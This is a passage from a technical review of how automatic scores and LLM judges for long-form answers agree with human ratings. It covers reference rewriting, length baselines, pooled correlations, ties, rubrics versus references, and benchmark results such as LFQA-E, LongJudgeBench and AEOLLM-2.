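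Human-written references are expensive, so Tang, Lu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each existing reference in ten ways, such as by changing its sentence structure, tone or formality (*Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, 2023). They kept the highest score for each output and measured how well these scores correlated with human ratings. For Chinese-to-English translation, the Kendall correlation rose from 0.145 to 0.194 for BLEU, a word-overlap score similar to ROUGE, and from 0.316 to 0.342 for BERTScore. The average gain across six metrics was 0.029.

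Averaging the scores across references instead of taking the highest turned that gain into a loss of 0.011. So the mean, which gave more stable rankings in *References Matter*, agreed less well with people here. Tang and colleagues suggest that poorly matching references add noise to the mean. Removing rewrites that had changed the meaning made almost no difference, presumably because a bad rewrite rarely gives the highest score.

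These results may not fully apply to long answers. Good translations differ mainly in wording because they have to express the same content, and rewriting the reference accounts for differences in wording. Tang and colleagues report that it also improves agreement with people on nearly every aspect of summaries. But long answers can also differ in which content they include, and ten rewrites of ground truth 1 would still not mention sunset or violet. To cover those differences, someone has to write new answers to the question.

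AlignScore and LLM judges can also use several references in a third way, as one combined text. Suppose one reference supports A's first sentence and another supports its second. A scores about 0.5 against each reference, so its highest and average scores are also about 0.5. Against the combined text, it should score close to 1. Combining the references makes the support score fairer to answers that draw on several good references, but it makes full coverage harder to reach, because the combined text contains more than any single answer needs.

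An LLM judge's prompt has to make clear that matching one reference is enough. *CLEV* (2025) therefore puts every reference answer into a single prompt, following the same rule as its human annotators. The judges still had difficulty, especially on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset that often lists many acceptable versions of a short answer.

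## How well each score agrees with human ratings of long answers

Most of the evidence on how well automatic scores agree with people about paragraph-length answers comes from four studies, three of which were mentioned earlier. The newest and largest, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), contains 1.3 million pairs of answers, each with a human preference.

The four studies asked people to judge different things:

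| Study | What people judged | Amount | Did they see a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Which of two answers is better overall | 129 pairs | No |
| Xian and colleagues | How correct and how informative one answer is | 2,079 answers | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues, LFQA-E | Which of two answers contains more of the reference's key information, or a tie | 7,323 pairs | Yes |
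| Jahan and colleagues | Mostly, which of two answers deserves a vote on Reddit or Stack Exchange | 1.3 million pairs | No |

Only the raters in LFQA-E were asked to do roughly what a reference-based score does. Raters in the other three were judging something else, so a score can perfectly measure what it is designed to measure and still disagree with them.

### Beating the length of the answer

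Xu and colleagues hired experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history. Each expert had at least a bachelor's degree in the field. In about half of the pairs, they compared an answer by GPT-3 with a popular Reddit answer, and in the rest they compared two Reddit answers with different numbers of votes. The table shows how often each method chose the same answer as the experts:

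| Method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% |
| ROUGE-L | 58% |
| BLEURT, a trained similarity score | 62% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 68% |
| GPT-3, after training on crowdworkers' preferences | 69% |
| Another expert | 80% |

ROUGE-L agreed with human ratings on 58% of pairs, which is worse than a rule that ignores the answers' content. This figure comes from only 109 pairs, because the history questions had no spare human answer to use as a reference. With so few pairs, the 95% margin is about nine points either way, so 58% isn't clearly better than chance.

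The rule probably worked because these experts valued completeness, and longer answers can include more. But it doesn't hold generally. On four other sets of overall preferences that Xu and colleagues tested, raters preferred the longer answer between 48% and 61% of the time. When crowdworkers judged only coherence, they preferred the shorter answer in 62% of one set of pairs. On the English part of LFQA-E, choosing the longer answer was right only 42.8% of the time. The annotators there gave no credit for information that wasn't in the reference.

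Length is still a useful baseline for any new score, because a score that can't beat it may measure little besides length. Length can also skew LLM judges' ratings. Jahan and colleagues looked at 419 pairs on which GPT-4o disagreed with the human preference. GPT-4o had chosen the longer answer in 248 of them and the shorter one in 171. Xian and colleagues found that LLM judges rarely gave long answers low scores, although people did. ROUGE-L scores fell as answers got longer, as expected from its length ceiling.

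Fan and colleagues later ran newer models on the same expert data. Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the experts 74.2% of the time, GPT-4o 70.0% and GPT-5 68.9%. They may not have used exactly the same pairs, so the comparison is rough. Still, GPT-5 did about as well as always choosing the longer answer, and all three models agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with each other (80%).

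### Closed questions and open questions

Xian and colleagues had people rate answers one at a time. Seven language models answered 50 questions from ASQA, 50 from WikiEval and 200 from ANTIQUE. The table shows Spearman correlations between each score and the human ratings:

| Score | WikiEval | ASQA | ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.11 | −0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.56 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
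| Matching the list of short answers | not applicable | 0.41 | not applicable |
| LLM judge, general prompt | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| LLM judge, fine-grained prompt | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

On ANTIQUE the judge is far ahead and ROUGE-L is useless. On WikiEval ROUGE-L is slightly ahead of the judge.

Xian and colleagues attribute the reversal to the type of question. WikiEval questions are about facts on a particular Wikipedia page, so a good answer has to mention much the same names, dates and events as the reference, and word overlap gives some indication of quality. ANTIQUE questions ask for things like advice, reasons and experiences. Two good answers may have almost nothing in common, so word overlap mostly measures whether the model happened to choose the same content as one Yahoo! user.

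This explains why ROUGE-L improves on WikiEval, but not why the judge gets worse. Part of the reason may be that the answers were too similar in quality. GPT-4o's average scores for ten models ranged from 3.03 to 8.66 on ASQA but only from 6.60 to 8.62 on WikiEval. When most answers are about equally good, small scoring errors are enough to put them in the wrong order. Changing the judge's temperature didn't change any ranks on ASQA, but on WikiEval GPT-4o's own answers came fourth at temperature 0, sixth at 0.3 and second at 0.7.

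ROUGE-L's lead on WikiEval is also small. It correlated better with human ratings than the fine-grained judge did for all seven models, but the models answered the same 50 questions and Xian and colleagues scored the answers against the same references, so these aren't seven independent results. The safer conclusion is that ROUGE-L can be about as good as a judge on closed questions, not that it is better.

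ASQA questions are also factual, but ROUGE-L agreed poorly with human ratings on them (0.11). Checking whether an answer contained the listed short answers agreed much better (0.41), and better than using Claude 3.5 (0.33) or Gemini 2.0 (0.32) as a judge. An ASQA answer is good mainly if it gives the right answer for each meaning of the question. The list contains only those answers, while ROUGE-L also counts the wording around them in a prose reference.

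The fine-grained prompt, which gives the judge more detailed instructions, raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.55 on ASQA. It made little difference on the other two datasets.

Xian and colleagues also compared question types on ANTIQUE and found that the judges did worst on questions that called for evidence or personal experience. They agreed with people slightly more about how informative an answer was than about whether it was correct, perhaps because the judges struggled to spot factual errors.

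### What pooling does to a correlation

The correlations above come from rows that Xian and colleagues label "Average", but they can't be averages of the seven models' correlations, because some fall outside the range of those correlations. On ANTIQUE, the fine-grained judge's correlations for the seven models ranged from 0.55 to 0.84, but the "average" is 0.85. For BERTScore, the lowest of the seven was −0.10, but the "average" is −0.24.

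Xian and colleagues write that they computed correlations "across the entire dataset", so these rows almost certainly pool the answers from all seven models and compute one correlation. Here is how the pooled values compare with actual averages of the seven:

| Dataset | ROUGE-L, pooled | ROUGE-L, average | Fine-grained judge, pooled | Fine-grained judge, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEval | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
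| ASQA | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| ANTIQUE | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Pooling can even change the sign of a correlation. Suppose two models each write two answers:

| Answer | Human rating | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, first answer | 5 | 0.12 |
| Model A, second answer | 4 | 0.10 |
| Model B, first answer | 3 | 0.22 |
| Model B, second answer | 2 | 0.20 |

Within each model, ROUGE-L ranks the answers in the same order as the human ratings, so both correlations are 1. But ROUGE-L gives higher scores to model B's answers, while people prefer model A's, so the correlation over all four answers is −0.6.

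Something similar probably happened on ANTIQUE, where ratings tended to rise with answer length while ROUGE-L fell. A model that usually wrote long answers would therefore get higher human ratings and lower ROUGE-L scores. Pooling had the opposite effect on the judge's correlation, raising it above the level within most models, because the judge could tell strong models from weak ones.

For finding one model's bad answers, the correlations within each model matter more than the pooled one. Within models, the judge's correlation with human ratings on ANTIQUE is closer to 0.71 than to 0.85. ROUGE-L's correlation is near zero both within models and pooled.

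Neither kind of correlation shows whether a judge gives the same grades as people. On ASQA, most human ratings were around 5, while most of the judges' ratings were around 3. A judge that always scored answers two points lower than people did would still have a perfect correlation, but it would fail many answers that people would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, also distinguishes between ranking answers in the same order and giving them the same labels. In 13 studies it examined, correlations between LLM judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

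A concordance coefficient reaches 1 only if two sets of scores are identical. *HealMed* (2026) used one to compare an LLM judge with medical experts on 45 answers in each of three languages. The judge and the experts rated completeness, safety and three other criteria on five-point scales. Concordance was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and only 0.11 in Japanese. In Japanese, 64.4% of the judge's scores were within a point of the experts' scores, but this makes the agreement look much better than it is, because one point is a large difference on a five-point scale.

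### Close calls and ties

Fan and colleagues deliberately made LFQA-E difficult by pairing human answers that had received similar exam marks or numbers of votes, and by using two models of similar ability, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, for the generated answers. Annotators extracted the key information from the reference, checked which parts of it each answer contained, and chose the better answer or declared a tie. A comparison took about seven minutes.

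The table shows how often each method's verdict matched the annotators'. The averages weight English and Chinese equally, although there are five times as many English pairs.

| Method | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the longer answer | 42.8% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| ROUGE-1 | 55.5% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.3% | 57.9% | 60.6% |
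| o1-mini | 62.9% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | 64.8% | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| G-Eval with GPT-4o | 68.0% | 55.2% | 61.6% |
| ChatEval with GPT-4o | 70.7% | 49.9% | 60.3% |

ROUGE-1 counts shared words in any order, so these results apply only loosely to ROUGE-L. G-Eval has the judge work through evaluation steps before scoring, and ChatEval has several copies of a model discuss the answers.

The random-guessing baseline of 33% is too low for methods that hardly ever declare a tie. Comparing the results with and without tied pairs suggests that ties make up less than a tenth of the English pairs and somewhat more than a tenth of the Chinese ones. Picking one of the two answers at random would therefore be right about 45% of the time, and ROUGE-1 is less than ten points above that.

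For a human baseline, Fan and colleagues had three more annotators, all with doctorates, judge the pairs. These annotators matched the English labels 73.3% of the time. ChatEval came within three points of that in English but did worse than GPT-4o alone in Chinese. GPT-5 did better than the other single models but was still more than eight points below the human baseline in English. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

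The gap looks much larger in macro-F1, which gives ties as much weight as each of the other two verdicts. People scored 76.5 in English and 79.9 in Chinese, while GPT-5 scored 47.7 and 46.7. The main reason is that judges rarely recognised ties. Of seven models that Fan and colleagues examined, GPT-4o recognised ties best, but it called a tie in only 9.2% of the English pairs and 14.6% of the Chinese pairs that people had called ties.

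Ties account for only part of the errors. Without the tied pairs, GPT-4o's average rose from 57.5% to 63.9% and o1-mini's from 60.9% to 65.8%, so both still chose the wrong answer about a third of the time. The judges often misidentified the key points or failed to penalise irrelevant and incorrect statements. In one example, about how police find a fugitive, GPT-4o marked an answer down for mentioning credit cards, claiming that the reference calls this method ineffective, although the reference doesn't mention credit cards.

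Some judges scored poorly for reasons other than poor judgment. At temperature 0, o1-mini's accuracy on the Chinese pairs dropped from 58.9% to 5.8%. Random guesses would do far better, so it probably failed to return a usable verdict for most pairs. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went from 53.3% to 60.6% in English when the prompt asked it to put its verdict between tags. Counting a judge's missing verdicts helps avoid mistaking them for poor judgment.

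Nearly every judge in the table did worse in Chinese than in English. Language may not be the cause, because LFQA-E's Chinese questions come from exams and its English ones from Reddit. But *MORQA* (2025), which has 16,041 expert judgments of medical answers, found a similar pattern. LLM judges generally beat older scores in English, but BERTScore and BLEURT did about as well as the LLM judges on some of the Chinese data. *MORQA* also scored expert-written answers against other experts' answers. The experts' answers matched each other poorly and often scored lower than GPT-4o's.

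### Preference and correctness

The human labels in *LFQA-HP-1M* come mostly from votes. When a later Reddit comment outscores an earlier one, Jahan and colleagues treat the later comment as the preferred answer. This keeps an answer from winning just because it was posted first, but it can't separate votes for accuracy from votes for a clear explanation, humor or a popular opinion.

To find out what predicts which answer people prefer, Jahan and colleagues scored both answers in each of 5,074 sampled pairs on nine features. About 70% of the pairs came from Reddit and Stack Exchange. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies the difference between two answers on each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that people prefer the first answer.

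| Method | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on nine features | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o, with definitions of the nine features | 69.8% |

The test set had about 1,400 pairs, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The simple model did about as well as the judges, and readers can inspect its weights. It still depends on language models, though, because Jahan and colleagues used them to score at least six of the nine features.

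Coherence (0.59) and completeness (0.41) had the largest weights, while factuality had a weight of only 0.05. If the weights apply directly to scores from 1 to 5, one extra point for coherence multiplies an answer's odds of being preferred by 1.8, and one extra point for factuality by 1.05.

The weights show that a score can predict this kind of preference fairly well even when factuality contributes almost nothing to it. This doesn't prove that people are indifferent to the truth. The tool that measured factuality may have been too unreliable to predict much, both answers in a pair may usually have been accurate, or voters may not have been able to tell whether they were. Xu and colleagues' experts, who were better placed to check, mentioned factuality more than anything else.

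A score can measure reasonably well whether documents support an answer without predicting which answer people prefer overall. Xu and colleagues tested QAFactEval, which checks an answer against source documents, on pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions using web searches. When the crowdworkers judged which answer the documents supported better, QAFactEval agreed with them on 69% of 149 pairs, and ROUGE-L agreed on 46%. When the crowdworkers judged which answer was better overall, QAFactEval agreed with them on 50% of pairs of the same kind.

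### The missing results for AlignScore

None of the four studies tests AlignScore. The closest substitute they test is QAFactEval, which AlignScore outperformed in its original validation. We might therefore expect AlignScore to agree with people moderately well about whether an answer is supported and poorly about its overall quality. This is consistent with a result from LFQA-E, in which FineSurE, another fact-checking method, agreed with annotators about as often as a coin toss would, on only 45.4% of pairs, even when it used GPT-4o.

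More direct evidence comes from short answers. Santilli and colleagues had four annotators each judge 450 answers to questions with a single correct answer. AlignScore and a prompted LLM judge agreed with the annotators more than the other five scores tested did, as measured by Cohen's kappa. AlignScore also clearly separated correct from incorrect answers at any length. ROUGE-L F1 favoured short answers, and its agreement with the annotators depended heavily on the threshold for counting an answer as correct.

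On these questions, support and correctness are nearly the same, because an answer that agrees with the reference is correct and there is little else to include. Long answers can also fail by leaving out important points, so the result may not hold for them. The PeerQA answers are closer to long-form answers, but people rated only how well each one matched a reference.

Researchers still use AlignScore for paragraph-length answers. In a 2026 competition on questions about patients' medical records, the official scores for answers of up to 75 words include AlignScore, ROUGE and BERTScore, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). Averaging several scores makes sense if each one measures something the others miss, but the average is harder to interpret than any single score.

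### How much agreement is possible

A score cannot agree with every rater when the raters disagree with each other. In Xu and colleagues' study, experts chose the same answer 80% of the time. A score's highest possible agreement with these experts may be above 80%, depending on why they disagreed.

Suppose 60% of the pairs are so clear that all experts agree, and the other 40% are toss-ups. Two experts then agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the toss-ups, or 80% of all pairs. Even a perfect scoring method would agree with an expert no more often than that, because it would match the expert's choice on only half of the toss-ups.

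Suppose instead that all pairs are equally difficult, and each expert has an 89% chance of choosing the answer that most experts would choose. Two experts agree if both choose it or neither does, which happens 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 80% of the time. A score that always ranked the majority's answer higher would match any one expert 89% of the time. So with 80% agreement between experts, the limit for a score is between 80% and 89%, far above ROUGE-L's 58%.

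For longer texts the limit can be much lower. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had five experts rank research reports by different systems. The experts spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three reports and could declare ties. Hwang and colleagues also collected figures from other benchmarks of this kind:

| Benchmark | People with each other | LLM-based score with people |
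|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| OpenScholar | 68% | 50% |
| ScholarQA-CS2, tested by Hwang and colleagues | 55.0% | 51.6% |

On OpenScholar, the score's agreement with people was 18 points lower than people's agreement with each other, while on ScholarQA-CS2 the two were close. The scores for both look about equally bad in the last column, but people agreed with each other much more often on OpenScholar. On DeepResearch Bench, the LLM-based score agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other, which is possible for the reason given above.

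When Hwang and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the comparisons on which the experts agreed, the Kendall correlation between the LLM-based score and the experts' rankings of individual reports rose from 0.25 to 0.36. Disagreement among the experts therefore accounted for some of the apparent error, but most of it remained.

Experts disagree partly because they are asked for one overall preference, so each decides how much completeness, accuracy or readability should count. Hwang and colleagues recommend overall rankings for comparing systems. To check whether a score measures a particular quality, such as relevance or support from citations, they recommend asking experts about that quality directly.

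## Whether a reference or a rubric makes an LLM judge more accurate

An LLM judge can grade a long answer with only the question to go on, or it can also receive a reference, a rubric or both. Chen and colleagues compared these four set-ups on LongJudgeBench, their benchmark of very long outputs (about 9,250 tokens on average). It has 1,944 instances from six datasets, all with human judgments:

| Dataset | Outputs | Average length (tokens) | What people did |
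|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 research reports in Chinese | 18,013 | Three experts scored each report |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 research reports in Chinese and English | 10,131 | Two annotators scored each report |
| SurGE | 164 surveys of computer science topics | 28,758 | Two experts ranked the four surveys on each topic, once for structure and once for content |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 263 pairs of creative texts | 3,509 | Annotators scored both texts for creativity, style and emotional effect |
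| VerifyBench | 316 worked solutions | 3,053 | At least two annotators labelled each final answer right or wrong |
| MA | 90 pairs of medical systematic reviews | 4,764 | Eight annotators chose the review with more insight |

Chen and colleagues ran eight judges, counting Qwen3-32B with and without extended reasoning as two. The reference is a correct answer, an expert-written report or other evidence, depending on the dataset.

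### What accuracy means here

On VerifyBench, accuracy is the share of final answers that the judge labels correctly. On the other datasets, Chen and colleagues turn scores and rankings into preferences between pairs of outputs and compute pairwise accuracy.

Suppose people give four reports 80, 70, 60 and 50 points, and the judge gives them 9, 8, 8 and 6. The judge agrees with people on five of the six pairs and ties the other. The tie counts as an error, so the judge's accuracy is 5/6 = 0.83, although it never preferred a worse report. A judge that often gives equal scores can therefore fall below 0.5 without ranking many pairs in the wrong order. A missing verdict also counts as an error, whether the judge refused to answer or the prompt was too long for it.

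### The averages

Creative writing has no suitable references, so these averages leave it out:

| Judge | No aid | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Mean of all eight judges | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Qwen3-Max with a reference was the best combination in the study, though it still disagreed with people on about a third of the decisions. The rubric helped GPT-5.2 more than the reference did, and Kimi-K2.6 slightly more. Newer judges may well score higher.

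### The pattern by task

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are Qwen3-Max's results:

| Task | No aid | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a final answer (VerifyBench) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Research reports (DeepResearch Bench) | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Research reports (RealDeepResearch) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Surveys, structure | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
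| Surveys, content | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Systematic reviews (MA) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

A reference helps most when the judge is checking a final answer, because it serves as an answer key. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines a correct answer as one that matches the reference. Without the reference, the judge has to solve the problem itself, and a rubric doesn't supply the solution. Although the solutions are long, every question has a short final answer to check, because the benchmark excludes proofs and open-ended questions.

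The unaided scores on this task are also worse than they look. Chen and colleagues drew their sample from a difficult set of 1,000 answers, of which 709 are wrong. If the sample has the same mix, a judge that marked every answer as wrong would score about 0.71, and no unaided judge scored higher than that.

On DeepResearch Bench, Qwen3-Max agreed with the experts on 214 of 300 pairs when given the rubric and 200 when given the reference. The difference is small, but all eight judges did better with the rubric.

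Neither aid helped Qwen3-Max on the systematic reviews, where its four scores differ by no more than three pairs out of 90. This may be partly because the judges' verdicts were unstable. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the two reviews, the unaided judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 21% to 56% of pairs. On creative writing, Qwen3-Max scored 0.59 both with and without a rubric.

A reference or rubric seems to help an LLM judge most when it resembles what the human judges used. The VerifyBench annotators had a reference answer. The DeepResearch Bench experts had basic scoring criteria for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, which are closer to a rubric. Survey content doesn't fit this explanation, because the rubric made all eight LLM judges less accurate even though the experts there also judged defined qualities (accuracy, coverage and depth).

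Because the tasks differ so much, the overall ranking of the aids depends on which tasks are in the average. Here is the mean of the eight judges again, recalculated with one task left out:

| Tasks in the average | No aid | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.526 | 0.554 | 0.587 | 0.579 |
| Without checking final answers | 0.522 | 0.555 | 0.541 | 0.537 |
| Without survey structure | 0.522 | 0.541 | 0.582 | 0.597 |

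An LLM judge is more accurate overall with a reference than with a rubric, but only because the reference helps more when the judge is checking final answers. On reports, surveys and reviews, which are more like long-form answers, the judge is slightly more accurate with a rubric.

### Better judgments or fewer ties

Some of the rubric's benefit may come from finer scores. On RealDeepResearch, a rubric raised Qwen3-Max's accuracy from 0.43 to 0.50, but its Spearman correlation with the human scores fell from 0.35 to 0.33. This is probably because scoring several criteria produces fewer ties, which raises accuracy even if the judge orders the reports no better than before.

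On DeepResearch Bench, ties don't explain all of the improvement. Qwen3-Max's Spearman correlation was 0.41 with no aid, 0.48 with a reference and 0.55 with a rubric.

### Why the two aids don't add up

On average, judges given both a reference and a rubric did slightly worse than judges given the reference alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that judges have trouble using the two together. They also report that prompts sometimes exceeded a model's input limit, especially when they contained the outputs, a reference and a rubric.

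The shortfall comes from one task, survey structure. Without that task, combining the rubric and the reference is the best of the four set-ups. Its gain of 0.074 is close to the sum of the gains from the rubric alone (0.018) and the reference alone (0.060), mostly because the two aids help on different tasks. On DeepResearch Bench, the combination was about as good as the rubric alone, and on VerifyBench it kept most of the reference's benefit. For the four strongest judges, the combination and the reference alone are within 0.01 of each other when survey structure is excluded.

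Prompt length alone can't easily explain the results on surveys. The four surveys on each topic total about 115,000 tokens before the judge receives any aid, but the judge reads the same four whether it is ranking structure or content. When Qwen3-Max had both the reference and the rubric instead of the reference alone, its accuracy dropped from 0.82 to 0.50 on structure but rose from 0.73 to 0.76 on content.

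GPT-5.2's accuracy on survey structure was 0.72 with a rubric, 0.31 with a reference and 0.15 with both. Random rankings would score much higher than 0.15, but GPT-5.2's rank correlation with the experts was close to zero rather than strongly negative, so it probably gave many ties or no usable verdict. This task explains why the rubric looked better for GPT-5.2 overall. Without survey structure, GPT-5.2 scores 0.49 with the rubric and 0.51 with the reference.

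VerifyBench offers better evidence of an integration problem. Half of its solutions are shorter than about 1,700 tokens, so input limits should rarely matter. Yet adding a rubric to the reference lowered accuracy for all eight judges, by 0.03 on average. Perhaps the rubric drew the judges' attention to qualities other than the final answer, which was all that counted.

LongJudgeBench can't show whether a reference or a rubric makes an LLM judge more accurate, because each dataset has its own references, rubric, text lengths and way of judging. A reference might help more on one task than on another because the reference is better, the prompt is shorter or the task has a definite answer. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the quality of the reference within one task, and compare both the reference and the rubric with irrelevant text of the same length.

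### The same reports with a different scoring method

How the judge uses a reference matters too. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested several set-ups on the same 50 Chinese tasks. The judge agreed with experts on 58.9% of pairs with a plain prompt, 66.6% with criteria but no reference, and 71.3% with both. Adding the reference to the criteria raised agreement by almost five points, whereas in LongJudgeBench adding one to the rubric left Qwen3-Max at 0.71.

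Du and colleagues had the judge score both the report and the reference on every criterion. If the report totals T and the reference totals R, the final score is T/(T + R). They did this because judges tended to give high scores to every report they scored on its own. Comparing each report with a fixed reference may bring out smaller differences and prevent ties.

The judge was never given a reference without criteria, so the results can't show which of the two matters more. The references were reports by Gemini Deep Research, one of the four systems being compared, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's reports may have had an advantage because they resembled the references.

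Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested all four combinations on BiGGen Bench, a set of nine kinds of task that include reasoning and tool use. The figures are correlations with human scores:

| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Criteria only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.487 | 0.591 | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.346 | 0.555 | 0.581 | 0.641 |

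The reference and the criteria both helped, the criteria slightly more. For GPT-4o, the reference added 0.104 when it was the only aid but 0.028 when the judge already had the criteria. The two probably contain much of the same information, because BiGGen Bench has criteria written by hand for each question, and a detailed description of a perfect answer includes part of what a reference would contain.

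Yamauchi and colleagues also found that a rubric describing only the highest and lowest scores worked at least as well as one describing all five, so a useful rubric can be fairly short.

### The RAVEL ablation

The strongest result in favour of references comes from writing tasks. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEL*, started with a GPT-5.2 judge that had criteria, descriptions of what each score means, and a reference text, usually by a professional writer. They removed one of these at a time and measured how often the judge preferred the same text as human raters:

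| Judge's prompt | Filling a gap | Expanding an outline | Editing a draft | Writing from an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without score descriptions | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without criteria | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| Without the reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the reference hurt accuracy most on all four tasks. But the comparison is uneven, because a judge that lost either the score descriptions or the criteria still had the other. Feng and colleagues never removed both, so they didn't test a judge with a reference and no rubric.

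In the prompts for filling gaps and expanding outlines, the reference also sets the midpoint of the scale, since a text as good as the reference gets 6 out of 10. Without the reference, the judge has nothing to define that midpoint.

The human raters worked in a similar way, at least for filling gaps. They were instructed to treat the reference as a 4 out of 5 and compare the other texts with it. Like the annotators in LFQA-E, they were partly judging how an answer compares with a reference, so it isn't surprising that a judge needs the same reference to agree with them. In *AbGen* (2025), which evaluates proposals for scientific experiments, raters instead score each proposal before they see the reference and can adjust their scores afterwards. This makes them less likely to mark down a good proposal merely because it differs from the reference.

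The 56% for writing from an instruction is harder to interpret. The judge prompt that Feng and colleagues print for that task doesn't mention a reference, so it isn't clear what they removed. The samples may also be small. Feng and colleagues used 50 instructions per task, and the percentages in the table are all even, as they would be with 50 pairs per task. The 56% would then have a margin of error of 14 points either way.

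Other studies don't agree on how much a judge needs a reference for open-ended writing. *HoWToBench* (2026) ranked writing models with and without references. When the references were removed, a plain DeepSeek judge's Spearman correlation with human judgments fell from 0.72 to 0.38, while a plain Gemini judge's rose from 0.27 to 0.75. The study may have compared only nine models, which would fit its Kendall correlations, so a few changes in rank could have a large effect. For medical answers, *MORQA* reports that using more than one expert reference generally raised LLM judges' correlation with human ratings by 5 to 10 points. The exception was a set of questions about skin conditions, where the experts' answers varied widely.

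### AEOLLM-2

The AEOLLM-2 competition lets us compare ways of using a rubric. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes 91 entries from ten teams. The competition used 640 research reports, apparently the same ones as in LongJudgeBench's RealDeepResearch. Four AI systems wrote the reports in response to 40 questions, and each question had four versions designed to produce reports of different quality. The organizers kept half of the reports hidden for the final test.

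Teams scored each report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. The overall score weights these four according to a rubric for the question. The table gives pairwise accuracy for five of the teams and the best baseline:

| Entry | Method | Overall | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSLIR | Rubric, one dimension at a time | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| ISLab | Automatically improved prompt | 0.78 | 0.51 |
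| TMUHLLA | Holistic scores, with a second method to break ties | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| IITBHU | Every criterion in one request | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| SCUNLP | Each criterion separately | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Baseline | GLM-4.7 as a judge | 0.74 | 0.62 |

A detailed rubric didn't guarantee a good result. RSLIR used one and won, but IITBHU and SCUNLP also scored individual criteria and finished behind TMUHLLA, whose method was mostly holistic. RSLIR found that reordering the criteria changed scores far more than rerunning the judge did, so it averaged the scores from the original and reversed orders.

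The SCUNLP team identified ties as a major source of error for holistic judges, which fits the LongJudgeBench results. Its method combines about twenty criteria into a continuous score with no ties, and it was the most accurate on readability. But the method also used a statistical model of the reports' structure, so the rubric may not fully explain its accuracy.

The human ratings for comprehensiveness, insight and instruction following began as scores proposed by a language model, which annotators then checked and revised. Annotators may have left plausible scores unchanged, which would favour judges that resemble that model. Only the readability ratings came entirely from humans. RSLIR's Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.69 for both comprehensiveness and insight but only 0.40 for readability.

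The preliminary scores can't explain the whole gap, because instruction following also began with them and the best accuracy on it was only 0.64. Readability may be harder to judge. LongJudgeBench avoids the problem because its RealDeepResearch scores cover logical structure, presentation and bias, the same three aspects as the readability ratings here.

AEOLLM-2 didn't compare judges with and without references. The teams also used different models and prompts, so the results can't isolate the effect of a rubric.

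### Agreement among judges

Some studies test a reference or rubric by checking whether it makes several LLM judges agree, often measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three LLMs graded essays from the Thai bar exam. Alpha was 0.77 when they had both the model answer and the grading regulation, 0.57 without the regulation and 0.47 without the model answer. The model answer therefore increased agreement more than the regulation did, but following it could have led all three judges to the same wrong grade.

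*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that LLM judges can agree more with each other without becoming more accurate. A procedure for clarifying a rubric without human ratings increased agreement among the judges on a set of news summaries, and the increase was clear even against a control with random clauses. But the judges' agreement with human experts changed by only −0.007, well within the margin of error.

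## Experiments that alter the answer or the reference on purpose

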